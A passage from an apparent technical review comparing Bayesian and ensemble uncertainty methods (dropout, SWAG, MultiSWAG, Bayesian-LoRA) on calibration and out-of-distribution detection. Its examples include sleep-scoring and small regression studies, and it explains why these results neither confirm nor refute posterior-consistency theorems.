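where $\mu_m$ is the method's average score, $\gamma_i$ makes some subsets harder for every method, and $\sigma_m$ measures the remaining variation. From the posterior of this model they computed the probability that dropout has a better average score than the ensemble. On their synthetic dataset, that probability was 0.014 with 30 training points and 1.000 with 50. On a dataset of building energy use, it was 1.000 with 50 points and 0.019 with 200. On a dataset of concrete strength, it was 0.450 with 200 points and still below 0.95 with 500.

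A clear difference in averages can also be hard to reproduce in a single experiment. With 50 training points from the synthetic dataset, the mean score was 0.192 for dropout and 0.206 for the ensemble, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017 between subsets. If two groups each test one of the methods once, on separate training sets, the difference between their results has a mean of 0.014 and a standard deviation of about 0.023. If that difference is roughly normal, dropout scores better only about 73% of the time, even though it is almost certainly better on average with 50 training points.

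With 50 training points, the measured coverage of nominal 90% intervals also varied, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points for dropout and 16.9 for SWAG. A single run at that size could easily make a well-calibrated method look poorly calibrated.

These figures come from small regression problems without a shift, so they do not transfer directly to networks trained on millions of windows. But the studies of sleep scoring and language models cover only a few shifts. Bayesian-LoRA's average advantage of 2.0 points over the Laplace method comes from four subjects, where the difference ranged from 7.4 points in its favour to 7.6 points against it. The standard error of that average is about 3.3 points. If each subject were an independent coin toss between the two methods, a given method would win at least three of the four 31% of the time.

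Training settings can matter as much as the method. Lin and colleagues retuned two of Bayesian-LoRA's training settings on WinoGrande-M, a larger version of the sentence-completion task. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.3%, but the ECE rose from 3.0 to 7.9 points.

In the sleep study, the best method depends on how one combines the results. The ensemble had the best average log-likelihood under shift with both architectures, but MultiSWAG had a better average rank than the ensemble (4.7 against 6.2) when Sørensen and colleagues ranked the methods within each group of animals. The intervals for both methods are probably too narrow, because Sørensen and colleagues built 100 overlapping ensembles from the same 20 networks. The broader finding, that combining separately trained networks helps under shift, has more support, because Ovadia and colleagues and Seligmann and colleagues reached similar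 conclusions on other data.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs needs only a ranking

The AUROC, the measure of detection used earlier, depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. Replacing every confidence $c$ with $0.9+0.1c$ would not change the AUROC, but it would make every confidence at least 0.9, whatever the accuracy.

Somnotate and Spindle, two older sleep-scoring programs in Sørensen and colleagues' comparison, show how far detection and calibration can diverge. Neither program averages over a posterior.

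| Method | AUROC for shifted recordings | ECE under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Spindle | 0.88 | 8.9 |
| Somnotate | 0.86 | 14.4 |
| MultiSWA, CNN-GRU | 0.85 | 7.2 |
| Deep ensemble, U-Sleep | 0.81 | 4.7 |
| MAP, CNN-GRU | 0.75 | 7.1 |

Somnotate had the worst calibration of all, but it was among the best at detecting unfamiliar recordings. Its predictions were close to certain everywhere, but they were slightly less certain on unfamiliar recordings, which was enough to distinguish them from familiar ones. With CNN-GRU, MultiSWA raised the AUROC from MAP's 0.75 to 0.85 without improving the ECE.

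Uncertainty estimates that help detect one kind of problem may not help detect another. With U-Sleep, the MAP network had an AUROC of 0.44 for detecting windows with signal artefacts, so its uncertainty tended to be lower on corrupted windows than on clean ones. SGLD raised the AUROC to 0.66. None of the methods consistently improved detection of windows on which two human scorers disagreed.

Raina and Schmah found that a Bayesian network detected unfamiliar inputs much better than an ordinary network when both were trained on very little data. With 500 MNIST training digits, the entropy of the ordinary network's predictions separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the Bayesian network reached 0.83. On handwritten characters from other alphabets, the ordinary network scored 0.15 and the Bayesian network 0.99. The ordinary network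 was therefore usually more certain about the unfamiliar characters than about the digits. However, the Bayesian network also classified digits more accurately (92.6% against 84.2%), and Raina and Schmah tuned its prior, so averaging over weights may not explain the whole gain.

The Bayesian network's advantage was much smaller when the networks started from pre-trained weights. After training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.92 for the ordinary network. A score based only on disagreement between posterior draws, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in a classifier, had an AUROC of only 0.61.

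Some of their best detectors do not use probabilities. One uses the largest raw score before the softmax, averaged over posterior draws. With 500 digits, it raised the AUROC for detecting clothing to 0.92. This score can rank inputs, but calibration does not apply to it because it is not a probability of being right.

The distinction matters when a system defers to an expert. If the expert has time to review 10% of the cases, the system needs only a good ranking to send the least certain ones. But a ranking that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs may not separate right answers from wrong ones. When Sørensen and colleagues discarded windows in order of uncertainty and averaged the error rate among the rest, MultiSWA with CNN-GRU did no better than MAP, at 5.5%. MultiSWAG with U-Sleep reduced the average error rate from 5.4% to 2.6%. If the system instead consults the expert whenever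 its confidence falls below a fixed value, its confidences must also be calibrated.

### Why these results do not test the theorems

The systems in these studies meet few of the theorems' assumptions. Neighbouring windows from one sleeping mouse are strongly correlated, so the data are not independent. Sørensen and colleagues chose the architectures and the prior variance by validation performance rather than setting them as a function of the sample size. Bayesian-LoRA leaves nearly all the weights at their pre-trained values, and its low-rank correction may be unable to represent the true function.

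A deep ensemble of ten MAP solutions is not one of the posteriors or approximations that the theorems cover, so its success under shift is not evidence for the theorems.

Poor calibration under shift does not contradict the theorems either, because a rat's brain signals from another laboratory may lie outside the training support, and different rules for scoring sleep stages would change the function to be learned. Even if a system met every assumption, a high ECE at one sample size would not refute a theorem about the limit as the sample size grows.

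These experiments can test whether a closer approximation to the posterior improves calibration under shift in practice, and they give little evidence that it does. Mean-field inference, which explicitly approximates the posterior, had a higher ECE than plain MAP with both sleep-scoring architectures. The ensemble, which does not sample from a posterior, had the lowest ECE with CNN-GRU and close to the lowest with U-Sleep.
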